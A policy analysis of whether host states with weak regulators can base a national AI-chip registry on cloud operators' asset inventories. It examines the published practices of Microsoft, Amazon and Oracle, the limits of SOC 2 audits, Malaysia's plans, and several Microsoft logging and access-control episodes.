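# Using Cloud Operators' Asset Records as the Basis of a National Compute Registry Where the State Regulator Is Weak

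## What a national compute registry must establish, and why states look to cloud operators

A national compute registry is a state's own record of the advanced AI chips in the country, with the location, owner and operator of each. AI chips are processors that perform the multiplications in AI models at great speed. The best known are Nvidia's graphics processing units, or GPUs, and analysts often use one of them, the H100, as a unit for counting computing power ("compute"). Data centres house the chips by the thousand. Hyperscalers, the companies that run cloud data centres at very large scale, such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle, own most of the chips and rent many of them to customers who use them remotely.

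Two kinds of government can use such a record. The exporting state, whose export law governs the chips, is usually the United States, and it wants to know that they have not passed to a buyer it has barred. The host state, where the data centre stands, needs the record to enforce its own law and to answer the exporting state's questions. A host state with few specialists can try to count the chips itself, or it can take over the operator's asset inventory, the database in which the company lists each piece of equipment with an identifier, location, status and owner. Taking over the inventory is quicker, but how useful the result would be depends on what a registry has to establish.

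### The entry and the three questions

A usable entry for one chip needs seven fields.

| Field | What it records | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Chip type | Maker and model | Power varies widely between models, and export rules cover only some |
| Serial number | The maker's identifier for that one unit | Without it, two sites can list the same chip |
| Site | Building, and preferably room and rack | An inspector has to know where to look |
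| Owner | The company that holds title | Sales and seizures turn on title |
| Operator | The company that runs the machine | It controls access and holds the logs |
| Status | In storage, running, under repair, scrapped, moved | A missing chip may have an innocent explanation |
| Date of last check | When someone last confirmed the entry | An old entry is weaker evidence than a fresh one |

The "owner" and "operator" fields are harder to fill than they look, because each can have more than one defensible answer. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, a public dataset from a research institute that tracks computing power, attributes some chips to a technology company although outside investors own them jointly with it. Microsoft rents capacity from neoclouds (smaller cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips) and rents it on to its own customers. Status matters because weeks or months can pass between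 the delivery of chips and their first use.

How far anyone can trust the register depends on three questions. The first is correctness, meaning that every item in the register exists and is as described. An inspector can test this by picking entries and going to find the chips. The second is completeness, meaning that nothing has been left out, and checking entries can't establish this. If an operator lists 10,000 chips and keeps another 2,000 in an unlisted hall, an inspector could check all 10,000 and find no error. To find the hall, she needs evidence from outside the list, such as import papers or the manufacturer's sales records.

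The remaining question is who runs computations on the chips, which none of the seven fields records. A chip can sit in its registered rack with a fully accurate entry while a company that could not lawfully have bought it rents it from another continent. The split between owning and using chips is substantial. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the compute they train and run their models on. Epoch AI had already counted chips by owner, but it had to build a separate dataset, which *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) presents, to estimate who uses them.

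### Who should supply the list

Researchers have proposed chip registers since at least 2023, and the proposals differ mostly in who has to report. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a register in which chip owners or data-centre operators report their chips and locations to a central regulator, with an update required for every sale. It rates this as highly feasible, with less than a year of preparation needed, and lists earlier work by Shavit, Baker, Jones, and Fist and Grunewald. It adds a second register for data centres that have no AI chips but could house them later, with a possible threshold of one megawatt of power, or about 1,000 H100s.

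Convergence Analysis, a policy research group, started from the manufacturers instead. In a proposal for the United States published before the 2024 election, it pointed out that Nvidia and AMD held more than 95% of the market for high-end AI chips, so two or three companies could supply the initial list. Tracking chips after their first sale is harder. Outside the United States, it would require a drastic expansion of the rule that applies US export law to foreign-made goods. The agency in charge, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), was also "severely underfunded", which suggests that host states are not the only ones with weak regulators.

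Other designs try to avoid depending on any single reporter. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes that manufacturers report output and destinations to an international body, whose inspectors would compare the entries with factory logs, customs documents and the deployment data of large cloud companies. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a register that follows each chip from fabrication to destruction, and notes that fewer than two dozen plants could make the relevant class of chips in 2023.

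A manufacturer's list is probably the better guide to whether a registry is complete, since it starts before anyone could hide a chip. But it goes out of date once a chip is resold, and a host state usually has no power over the manufacturer. The main reasons to turn to cloud operators are that they have buildings inside the country and know what those buildings currently contain. Another reason is that there are few of them.

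Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone held about a quarter, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). These estimates draw on company disclosures, analysts' figures and press reports. They exclude smuggled chips and do not show which country each chip is in, so a host state cannot use them to calculate its own share.

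For that purpose, the nationality of operators outside the United States is more relevant. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) compiles public information on 775 existing and planned data-centre projects in 123 countries. It counts a company as an operator if the company runs the data centre or provides cloud services from it, and uses investment size as a proxy for computing power.

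| Operator | Share of projects | Share of investment | Share of investment in AI projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| US company | 18% | 48% | 56% |
| Chinese company | 8% | 5% | 0% |
| Company from another foreign country | 12% | negligible | 0% |
| Domestic company | 10% | 11% | 19% |
| No operator identified | 53% | 36% | 25% |

Foreign companies ran about 53% of the investment, and confirmed domestic operators ran 11%. These shares are uncertain because Richardson and colleagues, who searched country by country, could not identify an operator for more than a third of the investment (the bottom row), partly because planned projects often have none yet. Their data collection also ended in the third quarter of 2024, before much of the recent building. Still, US companies ran about three quarters of the investment with a known operator, and the unknown operators would have to be very different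 from the known ones to reverse this pattern.

A host state has authority over what happens on its territory, but a foreign cloud operator's home government has a claim too. The United States and China both have laws that compel their companies to hand over data wherever they store it. The US government may therefore be able to obtain an American operator's records more easily than the host state that wants to use them.

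### Cloud providers as record keepers and verifiers

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) makes the fullest argument for enlisting operators. It proposes that governments use cloud companies as intermediaries, much as they already use banks to identify customers and airlines to check passengers. Providers would secure AI systems against theft, keep records, verify what customers do, and cut off those who break the rules.

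Record keeping, in this scheme, means holding on to information that the provider mostly generates anyway. To bill a customer, a provider must know which machines the customer had and for how long. From this it can work out a compute budget:

*C = N × P × u × t*

Here *N* is the number of chips, *P* the peak number of operations each can perform per second, *u* the assumed share of that peak in actual use, and *t* the time in seconds. This gives a rough ceiling on what the customer could have computed. Telemetry, the data collected from running machines, allows a closer estimate through on-chip counters, memory traffic and power draw. Heim and colleagues concede that no major provider publishes its exact metering procedures. They infer that the records exist because providers could not run their business without them. That seems a safe inference, but it doesn't show how good the records are.

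Verification requires more of the provider, which would have to check who the customer really is and whether the pattern of activity fits the declared purpose, such as training a large model or serving a finished one. Heim and colleagues think this is feasible for very large workloads, but harder where a customer disguises the work or splits it between providers. The provider cannot learn finer details, such as which data went into a model, without looking at the customer's code and data.

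Nearly all of this concerns the use of compute. Heim and colleagues also suggest a register of chips, but they intend it, together with spot checks, to keep the providers honest. They warn of "unusually strong incentives to collude on false reporting" where the provider and the AI developer are the same firm or close partners, as many are, and they expect governments to need additional capacity for inspections. A host state that builds its register from the provider's inventory relies on the provider for the list that was meant to check it, and lacks the inspectors the scheme requires.

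The proposal's test case was Executive Order 14110 of 2023. Under it, owners of very large computing clusters had to report the clusters' existence and location, and cloud companies were to report foreign customers who trained the most compute-intensive models. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* later took up the idea, calling cloud providers "key intermediaries", but added that self-reporting does not replace external oversight.

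Export law then brought back something close to the record-keeping role. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) describes an interim rule of November 2026 that requires a licence for chips destined for any data centre in the world that gives companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China more than a set amount of computing power. BIS expects suppliers to obtain and keep records of the data centre's customer checks. If a data centre will not provide enough information, the supplier must treat this as a warning sign and resolve it before shipping. The rule also places duties on the operators themselves, including non-US firms. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that this departs from BIS's earlier advice, under which selling computing capacity as a service fell outside the export rules.

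For five countries, including Malaysia, the rule also requires a licence for the chips themselves. Shipments for companies headquartered in the US are exempt if someone files monthly reports. These must list the parties, their ultimate parents, the destination, the product, its computing power, the quantity and the date. They contain much of what a registry entry needs, but they lack a serial number, a status and a date of last check, and they go to the exporting state.

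### The capability gap and how it can become capture

The capability gap is the difference in staff, skill, tools and information between an operator and the agency that oversees it. A cloud provider such as Amazon Web Services can bill for a machine by the hour or even by the second, so it has to know which customer had which machine at almost any moment. Malaysia illustrates the gap in information. On 1 December 2026 its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told Parliament, "We do not even know who is importing these chips." He had asked the United States for a list of buyers, as The Straits Times reported in *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*. His ministry also had no details from operators about their customers in China, according to The Jakarta Post's *Not all Malaysian data centers face new US chip curb, Minister says* (2026).

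Part of this gap is easy to close by statute. Royce Tan, an analyst quoted in The Jakarta Post, observed that the law had never required operators to disclose such information and that confidentiality agreements bound most of them. But a statute requiring disclosure would not give the ministry a way to check the operators' figures, and some operators could not answer fully even if they tried. A colocation company, for example, rents out space and power for other firms' machines and may know little about who finally uses those machines.

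Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator comes to serve the interests of the firms it oversees. It can happen without bribery. An agency that knows a data centre only through the operator's data will tend to see problems where the operator reports them, and will hesitate to offend its only source. Capture can also happen through hiring. The people who can read a large operator's inventory and telemetry have mostly learned to do so at such a company, so the agency must hire from the industry, and an official who hopes to return to it has a reason to be accommodating.

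Governments also fear losing investment. In Malaysia, data-centre and cloud projects made up RM123.5 billion of the RM350.4 billion in investments that the country approved in the first nine months of 2026, The Straits Times reported in *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*. On the day Johari told Parliament how little his officials knew, he also urged data-centre operators to go ahead with their projects.

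Malaysia introduced its own controls on the movement of US-origin AI chips in 2025 and promised to tell operators not to host or serve firms on the US blacklist, so it would be unfair to call this regulatory capture. But an official who doubted an operator's count would have a motive to keep quiet, because a third of the country's new investment could be affected.

Nuclear safeguards address the same temptation by requiring outside verification. The state keeps accounts of its nuclear material, and the International Atomic Energy Agency verifies them with its own measurements.

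### Whether any state has a working registry

No working national register of AI chips was publicly known as of early December 2026. Malaysia's plan is perhaps the closest to one. Under the law it is considering, applicants would disclose a facility's operator, its location and the number of GPUs they import, according to *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026). The Digital Ministry expects to put the bill before Parliament in 2027, if the government approves it. The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026) relays the observation that the minister had not said whether operators would have to give models and serial numbers, or whether anyone would inspect the sites. At the time, 55 of the 117 approved projects were in operation.

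Johari has said that the planned duty will cover only GPUs under US export control, so a data centre full of Chinese-made chips could lawfully stay off the list. If the statute covers only GPUs in the literal sense, most of Google's capacity could stay off it too, because that capacity consists largely of the company's own TPU chips.

In the United States, the Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department write rules for reporting unapproved chip movements and changes of end user. A House committee passed it 42–0 in March 2026 (ZDNet Korea, *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화*, 2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that at the start of December its supporters were still trying to attach parts of it to the annual defence bill.

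## The equipment records Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle keep

A host state that wanted to build a registry from operators' files would start with their asset inventories. Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle do not publish their inventories, but all three publish descriptions of how they manage them, mainly to reassure customers about the safety of their data. These descriptions are good evidence that detailed records exist, but weaker evidence that the records list individual AI chips, because Microsoft, at least, tracks whole servers, and the strictest controls apply to the drives that hold customer data.

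### One AI server's path through Microsoft

A server with eight AI chips, a common arrangement for H100s, normally arrives at a Microsoft data centre on a scheduled delivery. Staff must inspect and approve any unscheduled delivery before it enters a computer room. While the server is in transit, suppliers must follow chain-of-custody procedures that document who holds it at each stage. When it arrives, the asset management team compares it with the ticket for that delivery (a work order in the company's tracking software) and scans it into the asset management tool. This comparison is valuable for a registry because it ties a physical object to an earlier record of what Microsoft expected to receive.

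Staff then sign for the server, give it a unique tag and check it in to the inventory system. The server must also have a designated owner, who keeps its record up to date. The designated owner is probably a person or team inside Microsoft, not the company that holds legal title, so a state that copied the "owner" field into its registry could fail to record who legally owns the server.

Once the server is installed, automated monitoring tools help track it. Microsoft does not say publicly how often anyone checks the tools' output against what is in the racks. Repairs are documented more clearly. According to Microsoft's *Datacenter architecture and infrastructure*, technicians cannot start work without an approved ticket, and they document the work in it. If the server has to leave the site, its designated owner must explicitly approve the transfer.

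Physical security produces a separate set of records. Microsoft points cameras at the front and back of every server rack, logs entries and exits, and uses a metal detector to screen everyone who leaves the data-centre floor. It keeps the video for at least 90 days unless local law sets another period. Oracle (2023) stated in a standard security questionnaire that it keeps video for a minimum of 30 to 90 days, depending on the site, and access logs for at least six months. A regulator who compared the register with the racks once a year would often ask for the footage too late.

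When Microsoft retires a server, it separates the drives from the other parts and puts them in locked bins under camera surveillance. A security officer and a Microsoft employee escort the bins to an on-site shredder. If storage media have to be transported, they go in locked containers with tamper-proof seals, two members of the operations team supervise, and the recipients count the shipment and confirm that it has arrived. Elsewhere, Microsoft describes returning failed drives to their manufacturer after erasing or destroying them, which seems to conflict with its rule that media leave the computer room only for destruction. The two descriptions may cover different services or date from different years. A regulator would need the internal procedure, because the public summaries do not make clear what happens to the drives.

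The rules on sealed transport and witnessed destruction exist to protect data. An AI chip keeps no customer data once the power is off, so they do not obviously apply to it. A retired chip probably goes through one of the company's Circular Centers, which Microsoft's *Four pillars of a successful circular datacenter hardware program* (2025) describes. Staff there take retired servers apart, test some of the parts and use them to repair working machines. They sell other parts to outside companies through an online bidding platform. Microsoft reused or sold on more than 3.2 million components in its 2024 financial year, but it gives no separate figure for AI chips. Some retired servers go to schools or to training facilities for technicians (Microsoft, 2025).

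A chip can therefore leave the inventory in several legitimate ways, and a registry has to record which one each chip took. Microsoft may well have that information, since it uses a planning system that assigns retired components a route. But its published reuse figures are based on reports from buyers and recyclers, who measure what they handled in kilograms, so a state cannot use those figures to trace a particular chip.

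### What Amazon and Oracle publish

Amazon Web Services (AWS) gives much less detail. AWS's *Data Center Controls* describes a central inventory system that holds the owner, location, status, maintenance and "descriptive information" of equipment. Staff scan assets after procurement and monitor those under maintenance until someone resolves the problem. The inventory would cover several registry fields, but only for "AWS-owned assets". Amazon does not mention serial numbers, how precise the location is, or how it records equipment that belongs to someone else.

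Oracle is the most specific of the three about what an entry must contain. Its *Information and Assets Classification* lists the manufacturer, model number and serial number, the building and the location within it, and ownership "at the organizational level". Oracle also said in its questionnaire answers that its cloud division registers assets when it creates or buys them, and logs changes to their location until disposal. If Oracle follows its policy in practice, its register covers more of a machine's life than Microsoft's documented process, which begins when the machine arrives at the data centre.

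Some caution is warranted, though, because the answers date from September 2023, before most of Oracle's AI building programme, and Oracle wrote them itself and offered them "as is". The policy may also not cover new GPUs that are still in their boxes, because Oracle's *Communications and Operations Management* applies it to systems and devices "holding information assets", and an unused GPU holds no information.

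| Registry field | Microsoft | Amazon | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip type | Not mentioned; the delivery ticket presumably describes the server | "Descriptive information", contents not stated | Manufacturer and model of the equipment |
| Serial number | Unique tag for each server at check-in; chip numbers not mentioned | Not mentioned | Serial number of the equipment, system or device |
| Site | Scan on arrival; shipping logs for later moves | Location, precision not stated | Building and location within it |
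| Owner | Designated owner, probably internal | Owner, for Amazon's own equipment | Owner at organisational level |
| Operator | Implied, since Microsoft runs the system | Implied | Implied |
| Status | Monitoring, repair tickets, removal tickets | Status and maintenance | Not a listed field; changes logged until disposal |
| Date of last check | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle all keep good records of where their equipment is, and its status can probably be recovered from their tickets and logs. Their records are weaker on the identity of individual chips and the date of the last check.

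Microsoft defines the "assets" in its data centres as servers and network devices, so one entry may cover eight chips, with a unique tag that identifies only the machine containing them. Oracle's wording ("equipment, system or device") could include a single chip but does not have to. Adding chip serial numbers to these records should be easy, because Nvidia's standard management software can read them from running data-centre GPUs, though not from chips without power.

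For the last check, Microsoft describes routine inventory checks of its maintenance tools and daily audits of its keys and badges, but no regular physical count of servers. It very likely does count them, given that it audits keys daily and servers can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars each. But the published process doesn't give the date or method of the last count, so the host state would have to ask for both.

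None of these inventory descriptions includes the customer who is using the machine. That information sits in the billing and customer systems.

### Chips in storage, in leased buildings and under other owners

The documented processes work best for servers that are powered on and that the operator owns and keeps in its own building, but many AI chips do not meet all three conditions.

A chip may spend weeks with the server's assembler or in a warehouse before it reaches a data centre. Microsoft's published account covers the supplier's chain of custody and the arrival at the data centre, but doesn't explain how the inventory treats equipment stored in between. Oracle's register should include equipment from purchase, and Amazon scans its assets at some point "following procurement", but neither company mentions warehouses. An operator may therefore list chips under a Malaysian site while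 they are still in Taiwan, or have chips in a Malaysian warehouse that appear in no Malaysian data centre's records. A host state could avoid most of these errors by starting each registry entry when the chips clear customs and treating the warehouse as a site.

Chips can also reach their owner before there is anywhere to run them. In a podcast interview that the press picked up in November 2025, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, described having "a bunch of chips sitting in inventory that I can't plug in". TechRadar reported this as a plain statement that Microsoft had such chips. The fuller wording in Redmond Magazine's *Generation AI* (2025) shows that he first said a company without enough power "may" end up in this position, then confirmed that Microsoft was in it: "In fact, that is my problem today." According to Techzine's *Satya Nadella*, he was answering a question about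 a possible surplus of compute, and he lacked "warm shells", meaning buildings with power and other infrastructure ready for the chips. He gave no number and named no site, and his "inventory" could include chips that a supplier was still holding for Microsoft.

Chips in storage are hard to count in any registry that relies on operating data, because they send no telemetry, draw no electricity and appear on no customer's bill. A state that estimated the number of chips from a site's power use would miss them. They may also be the easiest chips to divert, since no customer's job stops when they disappear. The asset inventory is the only operator record that should show them, and someone has to visit the storeroom to confirm that they are there.

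When a data centre is leased, the registry's "operator" could plausibly be either the landlord or the cloud company, so the law would need to define the term. In December 2025 Oracle's finance chief, Doug Kehring, told analysts that leases cover the land, buildings and power for its data centres, and that most of its capital spending goes on the equipment inside (*ORCL Q2 2026 Earnings Call*). Fortune (2025) also reported that Oracle had committed to leasing multiple sites. In such a building the landlord may control the gate, the loading dock and the electricity meter while Oracle controls the racks.

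Oracle reviews its landlords' security. It checks the building's attestation report or recognised certificate, and where there is none its own staff assess the site, including the data halls, the loading docks and Oracle's own cages. These reviews do not count Oracle's servers. A landlord's delivery and electricity records are still useful to a regulator because they come from a second company. They are not an independent check, since the landlord depends on its tenant for rent, but a false entry would have to match the records of both firms.

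Oracle may also not own all the chips in its data centres. Kehring told the same analysts that some customers "may bring their own chips" and that some suppliers may lease chips to Oracle instead of selling them (SiliconANGLE, 2025). Clay Magouyrk, one of Oracle's two chief executives, told investors that the attraction for Oracle was having no upfront capital spending, The Stack reported. In March 2026 the company was still working on arrangements in which customers pay for capacity, according to Fortune (2026).

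One hall could then contain some chips owned by Oracle, some by a customer and some by a supplier, all run by Oracle. Oracle would presumably track the whole hall, because it has to maintain the machines. Amazon's description, read literally, would leave out the customer's and the supplier's chips. An operator could omit chips it does not own if the host state's law required it to report "its" chips, but not if the law required it to report every chip in the building.

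Repairs introduce a smaller but constant stream of errors into a registry of individual chips. Suppose one of the eight chips in a server fails, and a technician replaces it with a spare. The server keeps its tag and its place in the rack, so the operator's inventory entry remains correct, but the chip registry still lists the removed chip and omits its replacement. If a site had 10,000 chips and technicians replaced 3% of them in a year, 300 entries would be wrong by year's end unless the registry was updated from each repair ticket. An inspector who found a mismatch could not tell a repair from a diversion without seeing the ticket.

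Microsoft keeps spares of critical components on site, but its "assets" are servers and network devices, so a loose chip in a parts cabinet may have no entry of its own in the asset records. The state would have to ask for the spare-parts records separately.

### What a SOC 2 report tests

Operators usually cite a SOC 2 report to show that their controls are reliable. In this report, an accounting firm gives its opinion on a service company's controls, using criteria published by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. The operator's management first describes its system and controls and formally asserts that the description is fair. The accounting firm, which the operator hires and pays, then examines the description. Microsoft explains that the auditor's opinion covers whether the description is fair, whether the controls are suitably designed and, in a Type 2 report, whether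 they worked over a stated period.

Microsoft's *System and Organization Controls (SOC) 2 Report* for its Azure cloud, which covers the year to 30 September 2024, opens with the auditor's opinion, followed by management's assertion. Management then describes its own system for more than 80 pages, before the auditor sets out the tests and their results.

Auditors mostly test these controls by sampling. If management states that staff compare every delivery with a ticket, the auditor picks some deliveries from the company's log and looks for evidence that someone made the comparison. If the evidence is there, the control passes. The auditor does not need to know how many servers the company has, let alone how many chips. A delivery that nobody logged cannot appear in the sample, so the test is weakest on completeness, where the registry most needs help.

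Microsoft lists eight data-centre security controls covered by its SOC 2 report. They cover physical access (granting, verifying and reviewing it), locks and surveillance, maintenance and environmental protection of the building, and incident response. None is a count of equipment. The full report contains many other controls, some of which may well concern the inventory. But a favourable opinion on those would mean only that staff followed the inventory procedure in the cases the auditor examined, without certifying the equipment total.

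The audits can involve more than reviewing paperwork. At AWS, outside auditors may examine data-centre equipment, review camera footage and test the disposal of storage media, depending on the certification. The accounting firm is paid by the company it audits, but its opinion still has some value because the firm has its licence and reputation to protect. The audits' limited scope is a more practical worry. Each report covers particular services, places and dates, so it may not include a data centre that opened last month in the host state.

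Two related reports are even less useful for counting chips. Microsoft's *System and Organization Controls (SOC) 1 Type 2* explains that a SOC 1 report covers controls that matter for the financial reporting of the operator's *customers*, so it is not an audit of Microsoft's own equipment accounts. A SOC 3 report is a short public version of the SOC 2 that leaves out the detailed tests. According to Microsoft's *System and Organization Controls (SOC) 3*, the report contains management's assertion and the auditor's opinion on that assertion, and anyone may distribute it.

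The standard terms of a full SOC 2 report restrict it to certain readers. These usually include regulators who know enough to understand it, but being a permitted reader does not give a regulator the right to demand a copy. Microsoft makes its audit reports available on an online portal, and Oracle lets its cloud customers download theirs. Many ministries buy cloud services, so a regulator might obtain the report as a customer or through another agency that is one, although confidentiality terms could limit what it does with the contents. A statute requiring the operator to hand over the report would give the regulator more secure access.

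Reading the SOC report would tell the regulator little about the hardware. Even professional auditors tend not to look beyond it. *Auditing the Cloud* (Kohnke, 2020), a guide for auditors of companies that use Azure, sends them to Microsoft's portal for the SOC results and concentrates on the customers' own settings.

A state can try to change what the auditor tests. Germany's information-security agency has its own catalogue of cloud-security criteria, C5, and Microsoft had its auditor examine its German cloud against both C5 and the SOC 2 criteria. The later Azure report also includes C5. Another host state could write a criterion requiring every AI chip in the country to have an inventory entry with a serial number and a recent physical check. The operator would still choose and pay the auditor, but the auditor's opinion would cover the chip inventory. It is less certain that a small country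 could get its own criterion into a global company's audit. Germany is a large market, and its agency has the specialists to write and maintain the catalogue.

### The commercial case for trusting the records

The best argument for relying on operators' inventories is that a cloud company could not run its business without them. Heim and colleagues drew this inference about metering records, and the argument extends it to equipment records. It does not depend on SOC 2.

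The most obvious reason to keep these records is billing. A forgotten machine earns nothing, and a customer charged for a machine that does not exist will complain. Operators also need the records to calculate depreciation. If an operator buys a server for $300,000 and expects to use it for five years, it records $60,000 in depreciation each year, so its finance department needs to know when the server entered and left service. An operator that insures its equipment has to be able to prove what was in the building before a fire. Security staff need a list too, because they cannot update the software on a machine they don't know about.

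The scale of spending has made these reasons stronger. Fortune reported that Oracle's capital spending was $21.2 billion in its 2025 financial year and that it expected to spend $50 billion in the next. Its free cash flow over the preceding twelve months was minus $24.7 billion. Kehring told analysts that Oracle buys equipment very late in the construction of a data centre so that the spending produces revenue quickly. A company in that position has strong reason not to lose a shipment of chips. Outside auditors also examine its annual accounts, in which the equipment is one of the largest items, and executives who falsify those accounts risk prosecution.

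This is a strong case for letting the operator supply the first draft of the list. The operator has stronger reasons and better means than the host state to get it right.

But the commercial motives behind audited accounts protect correctness much more than completeness. With equipment, a financial auditor worries mainly that the company has claimed assets it does not have, because that would make it look richer than it is. Investors worry less about chips that are in the building but missing from the books, and chips that belong to a customer should not be in the operator's accounts as its property.

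Financial audits are also too coarse to verify how many chips a company holds in one country. Auditors look for errors large enough to affect an investor's judgment of the whole company, and they do not certify a figure for each host country. Half of one percent of Oracle's planned $50 billion in spending would be $250 million, or more than 8,000 chips at an assumed price of $30,000 each. An error of this size might not matter much to Oracle's shareholders, but it would matter a great deal to a government trying to find out whether a barred buyer had obtained a large cluster.

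A larger limit is that companies with good reason to keep accurate records may have no reason to share them. Oracle keeps its internal audit findings confidential and does not share its plans for fixing them outside the company. At a Microsoft data centre, a visitor must sign a non-disclosure agreement, wait for management to review and approve the visit, and stay with an escort throughout. These rules are sensible for a building that holds other people's data, but unless the law gives a state inspector a right of entry, they would apply to her too, and the company would decide whether and when she got in.

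An operator can keep accurate records and still delay sharing them with the government. If it discovers that 200 chips are missing, it has every reason to correct its own inventory immediately. But it also has a reason to consult its lawyers before telling a government that could fine it or hold up its next import licence. Until it reports the change, the national registry would still show the chips in their racks. A host state that wants the same records the operator's finance department uses has to require them by law, with serial numbers, a short deadline for reporting changes, and a penalty for leaving chips out.

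## What access logs showed in three Microsoft episodes

An access log records who entered a room or system, when, and what they did there. It can help explain a change in the asset inventory or reveal one that was not recorded. Data centres produce three kinds of access log, which help answer different registry questions.

| Log | What it records | Where it helps a registry |
|---|---|---|
| Building entry | Badge use, door openings, visitors, keys issued | Correctness, by showing who was in the room when a listed chip disappeared; sometimes completeness, if staff keep entering a hall that is listed as empty |
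| Administrators' actions | Staff sign-ins, commands run, settings and records changed | Correctness, by showing who edited an entry; sometimes completeness, if engineers are maintaining a machine that is not in the inventory |
| Customers' use | Account sign-ins, services used, amounts consumed | Who uses the chips |

Microsoft matches each physical key to the badge of the person who takes it, and its door alarms report every opening, but none of the access logs includes a count of chips. A regulator could learn from these records that a technician spent two hours in a hall at night, but not whether he left with a chip. Visitors are harder to follow because their badges don't open doors and the door records presumably show only their escort.

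Three episodes at Microsoft between 2024 and 2026 show what can go wrong with administrators' and customers' logs. None concerned AI chips, but a registry would depend on the same kinds of logs.

### The missing security logs of September 2024

Microsoft's services send their logs, some of them through small programs called monitoring agents, to central servers, where Microsoft checks them for signs of an attack. On 2 September 2024, at about 23:00 UTC, some of these agents began to fail. Help Net Security's *Microsoft lost some customers’ cloud security logs* quotes the company's incident review, in which it traced the failure to a bug in the agents. Microsoft had triggered that bug by releasing a fix for a different one in its log-collection service.

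The agents kept collecting log entries but could not upload them. According to CISO2CISO, a security news site, the agents held the entries in temporary storage on each machine, and once that storage was full, new entries overwrote the oldest ones. Microsoft could not recover the overwritten entries.

Microsoft detected the problem on 5 September. Two weeks later its engineers started periodically restarting the agents or servers, which only partly helped. Reports differ on when the problem ended. The notice to customers, which Business Insider saw, lists the affected period as 2 to 19 September. Techzine dates the fix to 30 September, and the technology site Digitpatrox reports that some services were affected until 3 October. The dates may be compatible, since the restarts began around 19 September.

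Eight services had potentially incomplete logs. Two were Sentinel, which warns customers of possible attacks, and Entra, which manages accounts and sign-ins. The others were Azure Monitor, Logic Apps, Healthcare APIs, Trusted Signing, Virtual Desktop and Power Platform. None of the eight is an equipment inventory or a door system. The Entra gap would matter most to a registry, because sign-in records help establish who used an account.

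Microsoft told affected customers privately, through its Microsoft 365 portal, and the public found out from Business Insider. The notice Business Insider saw covered events up to 19 September, so customers received that version at least two weeks after Microsoft noticed the fault. Kevin Beaumont, a security researcher, said he knew of two customers who had lost data and heard nothing. John Sheehan, a Microsoft vice president, told Cybersecurity Dive that the company had contacted every affected customer and had dealt with the fault by undoing a service change. Both accounts could be honest, since customers can easily overlook a notice on an administration portal. Microsoft also said the failure was unrelated to any security breach.

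If such a log contains few sign-ins for 10 September, the entries may not show whether few people signed in or the agent failed. To make gaps easier to detect, the operator can number the entries consecutively, so that a lost entry leaves a missing number. Each machine can also send a short signal every few minutes to confirm that it is still logging, even when there is nothing to record. A host state could require both measures, and could also require the operator to report any gap within a day or so, with the sites and times affected.

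These remedies would not catch every gap. Datadog's *Uncovering Agent Logging Gaps In Copilot Studio* (2026) describes a fault in a Microsoft product for building AI agents. From at least 29 August to 25 September 2025, Copilot Studio did not log four kinds of administrative event, including changes to the logging settings. The product never created entries for these events, so there was no interrupted stream or missing number to notice. Datadog, a monitoring company, reported the fault on 2 September, and Microsoft rated it "important" and fixed it by 5 October. Logging later became unreliable again for two of the four kinds of event, and it was still unreliable when Datadog published its account in March 2026. To find a gap like this, a regulator would have to have someone perform a known action and then check the log for it.

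A 2023 breach also supports giving a government its own access to the logs. Hackers whom investigators linked to China stole about 60,000 emails from the US State Department through Microsoft's email service. Federal officials discovered the intrusion in their own logs and told Microsoft, according to Cybersecurity Dive. At the time, Microsoft reserved some logs for customers on a premium plan. After heavy criticism, it opened them to all agencies that used its audit service and raised the default retention period from 90 to 180 days. A host state that wants logs for a registry should therefore set the types of log and the retention period in law, because otherwise they may depend on what the operator chooses to sell.

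### Digital escorts and the Pentagon

A complete log is little use to someone who can't interpret it. The US Defense Department allows only US citizens, nationals and permanent residents to handle its sensitive data, but Microsoft uses engineers around the world to maintain its cloud. Indy Crowley, who negotiated with the government for Microsoft, recalled that officials suggested hiring Americans to do the work. He said this would have made the move to the cloud too expensive for the government.

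Microsoft had US staff with security clearances, called digital escorts, supervise foreign engineers working on government systems. ProPublica, an American investigative newsroom, revealed the arrangement in July 2025, after it had been running for almost a decade. An engineer in China opened a ticket for a repair or an update, and an escort in the United States picked it up. The two met on a video call, where the engineer sent commands and the escort pasted them into the government's system.

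Matthew Erickson, a former Microsoft engineer who worked on the escort system, said escorts were there mainly to stop engineers from seeing passwords, customer data or personal information. An escort who suspected something could end the session and file an incident report.

The escorts generally could not tell what the commands did. If a script called "fix_servers.sh" actually did something malicious, Erickson said, the escorts "would have no idea". A serving escort said of the engineers' intentions, "we really can't tell". That escort worked for a contractor, Insight Global, on a team of about 50 people that handled hundreds of requests a month from Microsoft's engineers in China. In January 2025, the contractor advertised an escort job with a starting wage of $18 an hour. The main requirement was a security clearance, and technical skills were "nice to have".

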